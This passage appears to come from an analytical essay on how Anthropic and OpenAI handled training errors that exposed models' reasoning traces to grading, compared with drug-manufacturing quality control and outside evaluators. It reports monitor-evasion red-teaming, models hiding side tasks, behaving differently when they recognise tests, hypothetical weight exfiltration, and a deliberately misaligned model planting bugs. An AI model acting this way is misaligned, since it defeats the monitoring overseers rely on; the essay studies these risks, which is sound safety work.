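| Company's limit | 1 | 0.1 |

The exposure quadruples the number of missed attempts in both jobs. The website work stays within its limit even if the monitor catches nothing, so the company can continue it and stop counting clean traces as evidence. The cluster work was acceptable before the exposure but no longer is, so the company suspends it.

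To resume the cluster work, the company could strengthen its other safeguards until they catch at least 75% of attempts. It could also repair the traces, but the monitor would then have to catch at least 87.5% of what the other safeguards miss. The repaired customer-support model would have met that standard, but the repaired Python model would not have. A repair that made the model attempt less harm would also help, but the company would need separate evidence that it had done so.

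The third decision is which transcripts to use for training the next model. The company excludes traces from office work, where the exposure occurred, and checks traces from other tasks for the same omissions before using them.

Real companies don't know A, which may be zero or rise sharply as models change. Safeguards can also fail together, for example when a harmful command looks ordinary to both an engineer and a monitor. The calculation is most useful for finding which uses depend on traces, since those are the uses an exposure can make unacceptable.

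### What Anthropic did

Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview. In April 2026, its staff were using the model widely for research, model training and security, often as an autonomous agent. Some outside customers had access, but Anthropic had not made the model generally available. Its report does not link that restriction to the trace error.

The decision came closest to keeping the model without counting clean traces as evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any frontier model to give a full and accurate account of its reasoning, and that reading traces was not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. It considered six ways the model might contribute to serious harm, and rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against two and weak protection against the other four.

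One test suggests Anthropic's monitors could often work without traces. They caught 94% of attempts at secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena when Mythos Preview wrote no trace, compared with 97% when it did. The difference may understate the value of traces, because a model that can't reason in writing is probably worse at hiding what it does.

Anthropic still gave traces some weight. It argued, for example, that a model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server would probably have to make this obvious in its trace. Traces also mattered indirectly to its main reason for thinking the model safe, which was that it had found no sign of hidden, consistent bad goals. Part of that argument was that Mythos Preview couldn't keep secrets well enough to hide such goals throughout testing, but the training error might have improved its ability to keep secrets. Anthropic had only moderate confidence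 in this part of the argument.

Anthropic had warned that its rigour would not suffice for more capable models, and by August it had found exposed traces in the training of its later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too. Some of that training may have taken place before April, so this doesn't prove that a correction failed. Still, it raises the question of whether the first investigation was thorough enough, as it would for a drug company that found the same fault in a later product. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI systems, which may put the most effort into the parts that someone is likely to check.

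### What OpenAI did

OpenAI concluded that its error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood's review does not mention OpenAI withdrawing, restricting or repairing any affected model. In effect, OpenAI chose to keep using the models as before.

The repeated training run supports this choice for GPT-5.4 Instant. GPT-5.4 Thinking had no such comparison, so it would have been safer to stop treating its clean traces as evidence about rare or subtle problems until OpenAI had tested for those specifically.

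OpenAI also had more to lose from damaged traces than Anthropic did. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues called the monitorability of traces an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. The company describes trace monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI had no promising backup if trace monitoring stopped working, though it was investing in other methods.

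Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks spillover and inheritance could easily have done more damage than OpenAI's small exposure to such grading. If so, a company that finds and clears one exposed model may still place too much trust in clean traces from all its other models.

### Outside evaluators as a quality check

Both companies let in outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

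Two of these pilots could be directly relevant to a trace exposure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

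Outside reviewers have already improved the record of these errors. METR exposed the misunderstanding about Opus 4's traces by asking questions, and OpenAI added answers to its post after Redwood asked for missing information. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview. The employee's best strategy evaded the monitor almost every time, although Anthropic already knew of weaknesses at least as severe as any found in the exercise.

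Evaluators with inside access could also check facts that companies won't publish, such as the number of exposed episodes or the settings that control a penalty's strength. The public would still have to take much of the evaluators' reasoning on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed material.

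Critics doubt that these arrangements are much of a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the METR announcement that the group had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the pilot did not meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

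A drug company's quality unit is less independent than any of these groups because its members work for the company. It is effective mainly because the law requires the company to have one and gives it the power to reject a batch. It also reviews every batch, while a pilot of six weeks or four months can examine only part of a developer's work. A developer could copy much of this without new laws by giving an internal team the authority to stop a model's release or restrict its use after a training error, and by letting outside evaluators read and publish that team's decisions.

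### Where the manufacturing comparison fails

The syrup had to contain 90% to 110% of its labelled strength, but monitorability has no agreed limit. No research establishes that a g-mean² score of 0.8 is safe and 0.7 is not. A single limit might not work, because in the invented case the same monitor was good enough for website code but inadequate for the cluster. A developer can set its own limit for each use, but if it does so after seeing the results, it can choose one that the model passes, which would be equivalent to testing into compliance.

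Withdrawing a model may not end the risk from it, because later models trained on its outputs can inherit its habits. In its April risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that training on Mythos Preview's outputs could pass the model's tendencies to future models. It did not assess this risk separately from that of the model's own harmful actions, partly because it expected future safety work to take such transfer into account. The possibility of transfer makes it especially important to record which transcripts each model was trained on.

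A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably tell that the secret side tasks it was given were tests. To check for this problem in Anthropic's wider behavioural tests, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions.

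A flawed model can pass a test without recognising it. Anthropic has tried its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises. In the latest, the audit missed a model that inserted bugs into code only after it worked across several sessions with the same memory file, although Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. A developer should therefore examine records of real use as well as tests, although those records may contain few of the rare situations in which a model would misbehave.

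The last difference is that a regulator can overrule a drug maker. If the company's quality unit approves a batch without a proper investigation, the FDA can treat the drug as adulterated even if it passes every test. AI developers have no comparable rule for trace exposures, so the company that made the error decides how thoroughly to investigate it, which evidence to publish and whether to keep using the model.
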